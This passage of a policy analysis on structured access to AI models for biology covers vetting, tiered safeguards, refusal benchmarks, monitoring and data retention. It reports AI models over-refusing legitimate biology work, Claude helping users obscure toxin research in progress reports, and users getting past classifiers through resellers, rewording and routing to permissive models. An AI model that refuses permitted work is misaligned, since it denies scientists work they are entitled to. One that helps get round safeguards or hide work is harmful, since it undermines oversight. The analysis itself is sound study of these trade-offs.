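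A shorter period for projects is reasonable if the project approval covers more sensitive work, because the plan can change faster than the people do. However, a three-year project would need five renewals, and the work could stall at each one if the reviewers were slow. OpenAI's biology terms rely instead on the customer to report any important change to the information it gave the company. That is less work for an honest laboratory, but unlike an approval that expires, it fails if the laboratory forgets to report a change or chooses to hide it.

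### A public laboratory in Britain

In late October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, which could give scientists access to powerful AI systems through a public institution. The government is contributing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million between them. The lab will be an independent non-profit that works with public bodies, universities and companies in Britain and abroad, according to the government's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*. It will start by working to detect biological threats earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster.

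OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing power, model credits and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. These contributions probably cost the two companies less than their stated value, since each is largely giving away the use of its own product. Basecamp Research, a British company, will provide its biological models and expertise. Google DeepMind has promised research collaborations but has said only that it "will look to provide" access to its frontier models.

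This could give a British vaccine researcher free use of several restricted models and help from people who know how the models work. A cancer researcher will probably gain little at first, because the initial work is about outbreaks.

TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* says that further details were still to come when the plan was announced. The most important is who will choose the scientists. If the laboratory chooses them and the companies accept its decisions, a British public body will decide which scientists can use these models. If OpenAI and Anthropic run their own checks on each scientist, the laboratory's main role will be to pay for access. OpenAI is contributing through its existing biodefence programme, which suggests that its own rules will still apply.

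The people involved also know each other well. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*). Such ties are common in a small field and aren't evidence of anything improper, but they are a good reason to publish the terms of the arrangement.

### What vetting cannot detect

In 2010 the US Department of Justice closed its investigation into the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. It had concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from. But if the investigators were right, the attacker had a doctorate, long experience and a respected employer working on defence,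 which would have made him look like an ideal applicant for vetted access.

Imperfect vetting can still reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is an attacker, and the checks turn away 99% of attackers and 10% of honest scientists. About one in 900,000 of the people admitted would then be an attacker. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how well the real checks perform.

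The calculation leaves out who the remaining attackers are. A check on qualifications mostly turns away people without any, who are also the least able to carry out a model's instructions. Someone who passes has training, equipment and colleagues who won't be surprised by an order for materials. So vetting works best against novices, and although it makes an answer less likely to reach an attacker, the attackers who still get one can do more harm with it. When the help would let an expert make something new and dangerous, a good CV is weak evidence of safety, and the developer also needs to know about the project.

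An honest applicant can also cause harm without meaning to. When OpenAI introduced Blue and Red, it acknowledged that models with fewer safeguards carry risks from both misuse and misalignment, in which the model pursues something its user didn't intend. Checking the user's identity doesn't reduce the risk from misalignment. OpenAI advised customers to run the models in isolated environments.

### Who is left out

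None of these companies appears to have published how many applicants it has refused or where those applicants came from. The eligibility rules show more about who can't get access.

Independent security researchers can apply for Daybreak Blue but not Red, however good their record. Biologists who work alone can't join OpenAI's biology programmes, which require an institution. OpenAI also offers ChatGPT to academics through a programme that doesn't involve dangerous abilities, but *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* still limits eligibility to faculty and postdoctoral researchers in supported countries who have published in the past three years. If a company used the same criteria for vetted access, it would exclude doctoral students, who do much of the work in many laboratories.

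Exclusion by country is easier to see. The June expansion of Glasswing reached more than 15 of the world's nearly 200 countries. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute was the only government body outside the United States that had received Mythos for safety testing, according to News Times' *Inside the British Lab Hunting for Dangers Lurking in AI* (2026). Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, but their governments had to rely on what the British and Americans chose to tell them.

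The American export-control order of June covered only foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But Anthropic had no immediate way to check who its users were, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, according to Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use*. A company that can't identify its users can apply a nationality rule only by blocking everyone. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations with the government's approval.

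Better identity checks would avoid that, but they can involve storing a passport scan, a photograph and measurements of the user's face. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that an Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect such facial data without proper consent. A dissident or a scientist living under a hostile government has better reasons than most people to refuse to provide this data. Even a perfect identity check only establishes where someone is from, which is poor evidence of what they will do.

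Scientists in poorer countries face several of these obstacles at once. Their universities are less likely to have a commercial agreement with an AI company or staff who can monitor insiders. Price is another obstacle, although it has fallen. After the free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) that a user sent and $125 per million that the model produced. Anthropic charges from $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2, about a third as much. These scientists may also be closest to the next outbreak. A laboratory sequencing samples from an Ebola outbreak urgently needs help, and it would be a bad result if a vaccine company thousands of miles away could use the best model while the laboratory couldn't.

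Sponsorship can help with the cost, as OpenAI's biodefence programme shows. A regional public health agency or national academy could also vouch for laboratories that it already inspects. The developer would then assess one institution instead of dozens of small laboratories, and scientists without a famous employer would have someone to vouch for them. The institution might vouch for its friends, so the developer would need to be able to check some of its decisions.

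### Whether companies should decide

The objection that structured access gives a few companies too much power is stronger when those companies also write the rules for admission. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend access in its "sole discretion", without a refund. A biologist could lose a tool in the middle of an experiment and have no effective way to challenge the decision.

The companies also have their own interests. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two large security vendors, were launch partners in Glasswing, and any rival left off the list had to compete without the model. In biology, the company that decides who gets access may compete with the applicants. Anthropic has built a laboratory for physical experiments and announced in June that it planned to start drug programmes, according to *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report carried by Business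 Standard. A spokesperson said that the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, and Anthropic plans to work in areas that drug companies find financially unattractive. But academic scientists also work in those areas, and they may have to describe unpublished plans when they apply for access.

A dispute this autumn may make some scientists hesitate to send their research plans to Anthropic. The company announced that its AI agents had found an unusual enzyme system in viral DNA. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had used Claude extensively for his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said his unpublished work described essentially the same finding. The overlap doesn't show that Anthropic used his work, since two groups searching DNA databases can find the same pattern independently.

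Defenders of the companies can reply that a developer knows its model better than anyone and can close an account within minutes. If it weren't allowed to choose its users, it would have to release the model to everyone or to nobody. This is a good argument for letting companies refuse people, especially when a new ability appears suddenly, as it did with Mythos, but not for letting them refuse people without giving reasons.

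Competition between companies gives scientists some protection, because someone turned away by OpenAI can apply to Anthropic. However, both companies prefer established organisations, so an independent researcher may well be turned away by both. An attacker can also try both, and a company that wants more customers has a reason to make its checks easier.

Governments could do the vetting instead. The United States already does this for work with anthrax and certain other pathogens. Laboratories must register, and scientists need government clearance. A government has better information than a company, and citizens can challenge it in court or vote it out. But a Brazilian scientist cannot vote in American elections, and the June order shows that a government may sort people by nationality when it is worried about security. State control would probably make decisions more accountable to a country's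 own citizens but do little for everyone else.

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like it. Such a body could also write the criteria for vetting applicants. The companies would still run the checks, because they hold the models and need to act quickly. They would have to give refused applicants a reason and publish the number of refusals by country and type of institution. Applicants could appeal to people outside the company, and the company's own scientists would not see applicants' research plans.

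Most of this would reduce safety very little. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that a laboratory must name a person responsible for insider threats. Some details of how a company spots false applications must stay secret, but an appeal panel could examine those in private. Appeals would take time and money, and an overworked panel might approve someone it shouldn't. Even so, they would give wrongly refused scientists a way to make a company reconsider. Companies have less reason to worry about mistaken refusals than about mistaken approvals, because mistaken refusals rarely make the news.

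## Setting what each group may ask, and measuring what refusals cost science

After approving a group of users, a developer has to decide what they may ask that the public may not. Training a separate frontier model for each group would be expensive, so developers often give every group the same model with different limits. If a virologist and a member of the public then ask the same question, the developer can let only the virologist see the model's answer.

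### One model, several sets of limits

A developer can build some limits into a model's weights by training it to decline certain requests, which it then tends to decline for everyone. The developer can still adjust this for different customers by adding standing instructions to each conversation, such as a sentence telling the model that it is assisting biologists. How much these instructions matter depends on the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave five models the same 36 biology prompts under several versions of the instructions. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 27 to 87 points for the other three.

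Classifiers are separate from the weights, so a developer can switch one off for a single customer without changing the model. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, SecureBio tested the model without OpenAI's filters for hazardous biology questions, to see what the model itself could do. When a classifier flags a request, the developer can refuse the request or pass it to a weaker model.

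Anthropic uses these methods for Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model and cost the same, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for computer security and biology. Approved organisations can use Mythos, for which Anthropic lifts some of those safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that if Fable's classifier flags a request about computer security, the older Opus 4.8 answers it, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests.

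Passing a request to a weaker model hinders the virologist less than refusing it, because she loses only the difference between the two models' answers. But an attacker also loses only that difference. If the weaker model is nearly as good, passing requests to it hinders science very little, but it also provides very little protection unless the weaker model has safeguards of its own. The difference can be small. On a protein design test, Anthropic reports 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 82.6% for Opus 5.5, a cheaper model line, with its safeguards off.

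Because Fable and Mythos share their weights, comparing their scores shows how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. This gap of less than one percentage point is an average over many sciences, so it doesn't show how the loss is distributed among them. A virologist may lose most of what she wanted the model for while a physicist loses nothing. The gap would be more informative for protein design, but Anthropic's comparison gives only a Mythos score there.

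### What GPT-Rosalind-6 shows

OpenAI has moved towards the same arrangement with its life sciences model. It made the previous version by further training its general model, GPT-5.5, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026). On 30 October 2026 it released GPT-Rosalind-6 and described its tests in the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The news site Infobae, reporting on the addendum, writes that the new version has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's main model, with no extra training. OpenAI changed only what the model will answer and who can use it.

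One of the tests is a set of questions about biological risk that OpenAI developed with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy. GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% of the questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. Since both models have the same weights, and so presumably the same knowledge, refusals probably explain most of the 15-point gap in correct answers. These results are good evidence that a developer can make a model considerably more useful to approved scientists without retraining it.

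It also shows why a low score from a public model is poor evidence that the model lacks dangerous knowledge. OpenAI allows for this by calculating a second score in which every refusal counts as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 gets 85.0% on that measure, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in biology. (Adding 9.4 to 78.3 gives a little more than 85.0, presumably because the accuracy figure uses the most common of 32 answers to each question, which hides occasional refusals.)

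Every question in the set concerns biological risk, so the 29.2% is not the share of ordinary biology questions that Astra refuses. The figures also don't show how many refusals were mistakes. The extra questions that GPT-Rosalind-6 answers may be ones any vaccine researcher might ask, or answers to a few of them might help an attacker who got through the vetting. To find out, someone would have to sort the questions by how much harm an answer could do. The trial with novices showed that a written test can't establish what people could achieve in a laboratory with the answers.

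GPT-Rosalind-5.5 refused only 1.8% of the same questions, so a laboratory that upgrades may get more refusals. One possible reason is that Astra's trained refusals are still in its weights, while the older version had extra training that could have removed some of them.

The new version did much better than its predecessor on OpenAI's tests of useful work. Its score rose from 28.9% to 49.6% in medicinal chemistry, and from 44.0% to 61.3% on tasks supplied by working scientists. But these comparisons don't measure what scientists gain from fewer refusals, because the two versions have different weights and much of the improvement may come from the newer underlying model. Comparing the new version with Astra on the same tasks would separate the two effects.

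Because GPT-Rosalind-6 shares its weights with Astra, it has Astra's ability to attack computers as well as its knowledge of biology, and OpenAI therefore treats it as Critical in computer security. A biologist who qualifies for looser limits in biology shouldn't automatically get them in computer security, so the developer has to set limits separately for each subject. OpenAI also requires customers to have a qualified person review the answers before they inform an experiment, a publication or an important decision.

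### Scoring both kinds of mistake

Researchers can use SecureBio's BioTIER test to compare different companies' models on the same prompts. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote the 542 prompts and that each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. There are 249 prompts in the catastrophe tier, 149 in the tier for verified scientists and 144 in the open tier.

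A model gets one score for the share of the 398 prompts in the two risky tiers that it refuses, and another for the share of the 144 open prompts that it answers. Both are necessary, since a model could get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. SecureBio sends each prompt ten times. A block by the developer's filter counts as a refusal, and three small AI models vote on whether each of the other responses contains what the user asked for. An answer with warnings still counts as an answer, while a vague reply that avoids the substance counts as a refusal.

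The table combines results from Marshall and colleagues, from the regular runs that SecureBio began in October and, for a model named Beam, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Undated scores for the other models come from SecureBio's first round, published in July.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 99% in October and November | 37.3% on 29 October, 56.7% on 5 November |
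| Grok 4.7 | 88.5% in early October, about 80% a month later | 97–99% |
| Beam | 64.6% (November) | 97.2% (November) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% in May, 95.0% in July | 86–89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% in May, 73.5% in July | About 98% or more |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% in May, 68.0% in July | 95–98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% in May, 52.3% in July | About 98% or more |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
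| GPT-oss 120B (open-weight) | 47.1% | About 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (open-weight) | 5.6% | About 98% or more |

In the first round, which covered 52 models, the strictest models also refused benign prompts most often. This suggests a trade-off, but later runs show that it isn't fixed. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 28 percentage points more of the hazardous prompts in July than in May and answered almost as many benign ones. Nearly all of its July refusals came from a filter outside the model, compared with none in May, so Google had probably added a classifier or made an existing one stricter. Opus 5.5 recently improved on the benign prompts instead.

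Less encouragingly, the refusal rates of GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 on the hazardous prompts each fell by at least 12 percentage points within weeks, and Grok 4.7 has since followed the same pattern. SecureBio attributes Grok 4.7's fall to xAI's filters blocking less often, but outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended this. Developers usually publish their safety tests when they release a model, so those tests may describe safeguards that no longer exist a month later. Refusal rates for most of the other models SecureBio follows have been steady since early October.

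Ten of the 24 themes in the open tier, such as general questions about virology or bioweapons, are close to dangerous topics, because SecureBio wanted to find out where models start refusing. In the first round, most of the harmless prompts that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused were of this kind. Opus 5.5's benign score of 56.7% therefore means trouble for virologists, whose daily work is close to these topics, but not that the model refuses to help four in ten biologists.

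BioTIER also tests only the policy that SecureBio recommends for the general public. If GPT-Rosalind-6 answered a middle-tier prompt for an approved laboratory, the answer would be appropriate, but BioTIER would count it as a mistake. Models for vetted users therefore need separate scores for the two risky tiers. A high refusal score can also hide a gap in one subject. SecureBio found that one theme, which it doesn't name for safety reasons, accounted for over 40% of the hazardous prompts that the four strictest models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in that theme.

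### The same request about different proteins

Weidener and colleagues used a different method to find out what models react to. They wrote 47 protein design tasks, each in three versions that differed only in the target. The benign version might concern a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a bacterial toxin. If a model refuses only the last version, it must be reacting to the target, because the rest of the request is the same.

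On these 141 prompts, 19 models had refusal rates between 0.1% and 94.6%. Weidener and colleagues measured how well each model told the dual-use versions from the benign ones using Youden's J, a statistic that here amounts to the share of dual-use prompts a model refuses minus the share of benign prompts it refuses. A model that refused 95% of both would score zero. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh in overall refusals. Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier Opus versions and was no better at detecting dual-use prompts, so it had mainly become more likely to refuse harmless ones.

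It is debatable whether a model should refuse even the dual-use versions. One asks for a protein that binds tightly to a toxin, which could be a first step toward an antidote. A model scores higher on Youden's J if it refuses this request. Weidener and colleagues, who work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, wanted to know which models a researcher can rely on for legitimate work. For that purpose, refusing the antidote request is a failure, but SecureBio would probably want a public model to be more careful. A test can't settle this disagreement, because its designers have to decide what counts as a correct refusal before they can score anything.

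### Why a small error rate stops so many scientists

BioTIER has almost three hazardous prompts for every benign one, whereas in actual use, nearly everyone who asks a model about biology has a legitimate reason. This greatly changes what an error rate means in practice. As an invented example, suppose people send a model 1,000,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. The filter stops 19 harmful requests and misses one. It also stops about 10,000 legitimate requests, or about 526 for every harmful one it stops.

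The next table changes one of the three numbers at a time.

| Change to the example | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests stopped | Legitimate stopped per harmful stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 of 20 | 10,000 | 526 |
| Filter catches 99% of harmful requests | 19.8 of 20 | 10,000 | 505 |
| Filter catches 50% of harmful requests | 10 of 20 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Filter wrongly stops 0.1% of the rest | 19 of 20 | 1,000 | 53 |
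| Filter wrongly stops 10% of the rest | 19 of 20 | 100,000 | 5,263 |
| 200 requests are harmful | 190 of 200 | 10,000 | 53 |
| 2 requests are harmful | 1.9 of 2 | 10,000 | 5,263 |

The number of scientists the filter stops depends almost entirely on how often it blocks legitimate requests. Catching more harmful requests barely changes that number, because there are so few of them. If a developer cuts the rate of wrongly blocked requests from 1% to 0.1%, it spares 9,000 people, and nobody is worse off as long as the filter doesn't miss more attackers.

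The filter does more good than harm if a harmful answer would do more than 526 times as much damage as an average false refusal. That is plausible for the few topics that could lead to an outbreak, but not for biology in general.

If the system hands a scientist's request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, and the scientist still gets nine-tenths of the value, each mistake loses only a tenth as much. The harm then needs to be only about 53 times the loss from a full refusal to justify the handover. This assumes that the weaker model doesn't help the attacker.

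The example also shows why vetted users should get looser limits. If vetting reduced harmful requests from 20 in a million to 0.2, the same filter would stop more than 50,000 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Some limits still make sense for vetted users, because vetting is weakest against skilled attackers. OpenAI says GPT-Rosalind-6 still refuses requests for help with biological weapons.

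Nobody outside the companies knows the real numbers, and the companies can't know how many harmful requests they miss. Anthropic gave one indication of scale when it launched the first version of Fable, reporting in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, even with deliberately cautious settings. Even a rate of 4% would mean 40,000 interruptions in a million sessions, across all subjects. The example also overstates the filter's protection, because attackers can reword a request and try again. A filter that catches 95% of harmful requests may therefore stop fewer than 95% of attackers.

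### Scientists' complaints and the companies' corrections

The cautious settings annoyed many biologists. In *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, posted on cremieux.xyz, an anonymous biologist complained that Fable 5's launch safeguards kept people from asking about their own health or undergraduate coursework. The author argues that nearly all technology is dual-use, and that anyone who wants to restrict a model should first show with data that it is unusually harmful relative to its benefits. The same post argues that more machine intelligence can't speed up medicine much, because experiments on living things are slow. If so, refusals also slow medicine less than the author fears, unless models help much more with laboratory research than with the clinical trials the author mostly discusses.

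In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how saponin, a soap-like substance, helps laboratories remove human cells from patient samples before looking for microbes. They report in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) that Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, scored its answer at 75%. Four open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%.

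This is an anecdote about a single prompt, and the person who wrote it also graded the answers. The refusal came six weeks before SecureBio recorded the jump in Opus 5.5's benign score, so the model might answer the same question now. Constantinides also says that an Opus model refused to explain a basic term in DNA analysis in the same week that it freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. That is another anecdote, but it describes a real difficulty. Scientists who could plan around a strict, known rule can't plan around one that seems to change from day to day.

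Anthropic has responded by loosening its safeguards several times. The first large change cut Fable 5's biology blocks by 85%, as Constantin reported on 7 August 2026 in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*, that figure covers all the biology requests that Fable 5 passed to another model during Anthropic's tests, including any that it was right to pass on, so it doesn't mean 85% fewer mistakes, as people sometimes assume. The number of wrongly diverted requests probably fell by a similar proportion, since nearly all the diverted requests must have been legitimate, but Anthropic didn't report it separately.

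Anthropic made the change by rewriting its classifier's rules over several weeks with advice from experts, then retraining it and checking that it still recognised harmful requests. Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions about symptoms, laboratory results or coursework, and to healthcare workers. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5. A parent asking about a child's blood test therefore gained much more than our virologist, and the 85% is weak evidence about professional research. Anthropic acknowledged that some very low-risk requests would still set off the classifier, because it leaves a safety margin around the dangerous topics.

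In November, Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Help Net Security notes that the model still blocks most biology research tasks. OpenAI similarly says that its general model, GPT-6 Astra, responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. Outsiders should be able to check both companies' claims easily with repeated tests like SecureBio's.

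### From refusals to lost research time

Counting refusals doesn't show how much work is lost to them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges this limitation for BioTIER. One scientist may lose a minute rewording a question, while another may find in the morning that an overnight analysis stopped at midnight. If each of the 10,000 false refusals in the invented example wasted ten minutes, the total would be about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. If each wasted a day, the total would be many times larger.

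Refusals are doing more harm to research because scientists increasingly give models whole projects. Weidener and colleagues point out that when a model runs a chain of steps, such as predicting a protein's structure and then designing something to bind to it, a refusal at any step ends the run. If a project has 50 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly refused, the chance of finishing is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so almost four in ten such projects would stop. At a rate of 0.1%, about one in 20 would. Real refusals cluster in certain subjects, so a cancer researcher might never meet one while a virologist's projects might nearly always stop. Passing a refused step to a weaker model would at least let the run continue.

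Anthropic could measure the loss directly, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. It could randomly choose half of the laboratories that have already passed its vetting to get Mythos at once, and give the rest Fable for the first two months. The laboratories would record how long their tasks took and which ones they abandoned. Any difference between the two groups would show how much the public safeguards hinder the people they are least meant to stop. The trial would miss scientists who gave up on the models after too many refusals and never applied, so someone would have to survey them as well.

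## Watching how admitted users use the system

Developers need to monitor users after admitting them, because vetting only assesses applicants at the time they apply. A year later, a virologist's laboratory may have new staff and a different project, or somebody may have stolen a colleague's password. An attacker with a good CV also looks like any other scientist until he starts using the model. Without monitoring, developers would rarely find out that their vetting had failed.

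To monitor users, the developer, or a cloud company working with it, stores their requests and the system's answers for a set period, and software searches these records for suspicious patterns. A specialist then reads what the software flagged, because it takes a biologist to tell an odd experiment from a routine one. If the specialist is still worried, the developer can ask the user or her employer to explain. It can also suspend the account and report the case to other developers or the authorities. The developer can ask for an explanation based on the specialist's doubts alone, but it should have stronger evidence before cutting off a laboratory, unless waiting for an answer would be dangerous.

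### What a month of requests can show

By reviewing a month of the virologist's questions, the developer may be able to tell whether her work resembles the project it approved, and whether someone in another country has started using her account. It can't tell what she is working on from her one question about a surface protein.

The same is true of computer attacks. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping that one works, and that espionage and extortion campaigns show up only when software compares many requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on eight months of misuse, describes a user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau and used the company's Claude models to buy goods with military uses. The user asked for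 price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers, and each request looked mundane by itself.

Patterns can also mislead. A virologist who drops her project to work on a new outbreak will suddenly change topics. Most flags will concern honest users, for the same reason that most refusals do, but a flag does little harm if a specialist can clear it without interrupting the scientist. Suppose, for illustration, that the software flags 100 honest laboratories a month and each review takes two hours. The developer then needs a little more than one full-time specialist, and no laboratory has to stop work. A developer with too few specialists would be tempted to suspend users before reviewing their flags.

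### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes five cases of biological research that the company thought could support weapons development. It believes nobody in the private sector had published such evidence before.

| Research | What Claude did |
|---|---|
| A grant application on making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | The classifier blocked the application. Claude later edited other documents from the research. |
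| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Two of Anthropic's weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and editing over several weeks. |
| A grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour. |
| Venom molecules, with painkillers among the stated goals | The work went ahead largely unblocked. |
| The redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The work went ahead largely unblocked, and Claude helped write progress reports that kept the toxins' identities vague. |

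All the users had bypassed the limits on using Claude in certain countries, in several cases through resellers. Anthropic banned their accounts. It describes the users as working scientists and adds, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It also acknowledges that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work.

Anthropic separately searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* misreads the report by describing all 35 as potentially concerning. Anthropic was worried about fewer of them, but doesn't say how many. The headline also overstates how well the safeguards worked, because in three of the five cases the classifiers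 let most or all of the work through and the bans came afterwards.

None of the five cases involved a Fable or Mythos model, and the report doesn't describe any of the users as members of a vetted programme. The cases therefore show what monitoring can find among people who were never supposed to have access, but they are little evidence of how often approved scientists misuse their access.

### How far to believe the report

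The sceptics' first complaint is that nobody can check Anthropic's account. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who accused the media of repeating Anthropic's claims without asking meaningful questions. An anonymous post is a weak source, but the criticism has some merit. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. Outside biologists therefore cannot examine the research and dispute Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic says naming the scientists could expose them to harm.

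Anthropic also had something to gain from publishing the report. According to *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026), the report came out while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers had announced his resignation over safety. Warning that a model could be dangerous also promotes it as capable. In the report, Anthropic concludes that developers need vetted access and stored records, both of which it already had.

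On the other hand, the report includes a lot that is embarrassing to Anthropic. The platform behind the chikungunya application was back within days of the ban, and its developer then used Claude to write much of the code that sent biology requests to more permissive models. A company inventing cases to make its safeguards look good would be unlikely to include this. But these failures also support Anthropic's argument that classifiers aren't enough, so they are better evidence that the cases are real than that Anthropic chose them fairly.

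Even if Anthropic's facts are all correct, they may not mean what it suggests. Anyone in an excluded country, including a cancer researcher, has to hide their location to use Claude at all, so the concealment that Anthropic treats as a warning sign is almost no evidence about the purpose of the research. Wanting a model that refuses less is similarly weak evidence, because many biologists with harmless questions want one too. The planned use of a military institute and the vague progress reports are more informative, but armies also develop vaccines, and a national programme may have ordinary reasons to keep its work confidential.

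Anthropic's best reply draws on the Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. If a scientist can sincerely deny that her work is for a weapon and be wrong, establishing her intent isn't enough to rule out a weapon. A reviewer would learn more by asking what the experiments would produce and who would control the results.

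The report is good evidence that monitoring finds research that classifiers miss but that deserves a closer look. It isn't evidence that any of these scientists was building a weapon, and Anthropic doesn't present the cases as a sign that such threats are imminent. A few independent biologists could examine the files in confidence and publish how many cases they found worrying, without naming anyone. That would answer much of the sceptics' complaint.

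Anthropic also had an easier decision than it would have had with an approved user. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that the company chose to act with caution rather than wait for certainty. It could do this because the users had broken its regional rules, which let it ban them without deciding whether their research was dangerous. If requests from a vetted virologist in Boston start to look strange, she has broken no such rule, and the developer has to judge the research itself.

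### Records that customers don't want anyone to keep

A hospital's requests may contain patients' histories, and a drug company's may describe side effects that it hasn't yet reported. Many organisations therefore used Claude under zero data retention, under which Anthropic discards requests and answers instead of storing them. Scientists with unpublished results also have reason to want this, as the dispute over the enzyme discovery showed.

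In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew the option for its Mythos and Fable models and began keeping requests and answers for 30 days. By default, no employee can read them. If software flags a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers may open it, which creates an entry in a log that reviewers can't alter. After 30 days Anthropic deletes everything except conversations its software has flagged or the law requires it to keep.

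Customers objected to the retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* says that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because storing the data would violate privacy rules. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says only that many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the models difficult to use with retention. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that Anthropic had expected the requirement to be unpopular and to threaten its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI still offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models.

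Anthropic partly gave way in September and let eligible customers use Fable without retention until it had a replacement. Anthropic says it later allowed the same for some security teams using Mythos 5.2 if they already had zero retention. The classifiers still checked each request as it arrived. But for a while, some of the people with the loosest limits on computer attacks also left the fewest records, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's argument that serious misuse shows only across many requests.

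Anthropic opened the replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to eligible customers as a public beta on 23 November 2026, after Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried it privately, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and Anthropic's software scans them there. When the software finds a worrying pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which gives the type of harm and identifies the conversations but doesn't include their text.

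| | Anthropic's standard 30-day rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Zero retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the records | Anthropic or its cloud partner | The customer, in its own cloud account | Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partner |
| What software can check | Single requests and patterns over time | Single requests and patterns over time | Single requests |
| Who reviews a suspicious pattern | Approved reviewers | The customer's staff | Nobody, since there are no records to search |
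| What Anthropic can see | The flagged conversation | The alert, without the conversation | What its classifiers catch at the time |

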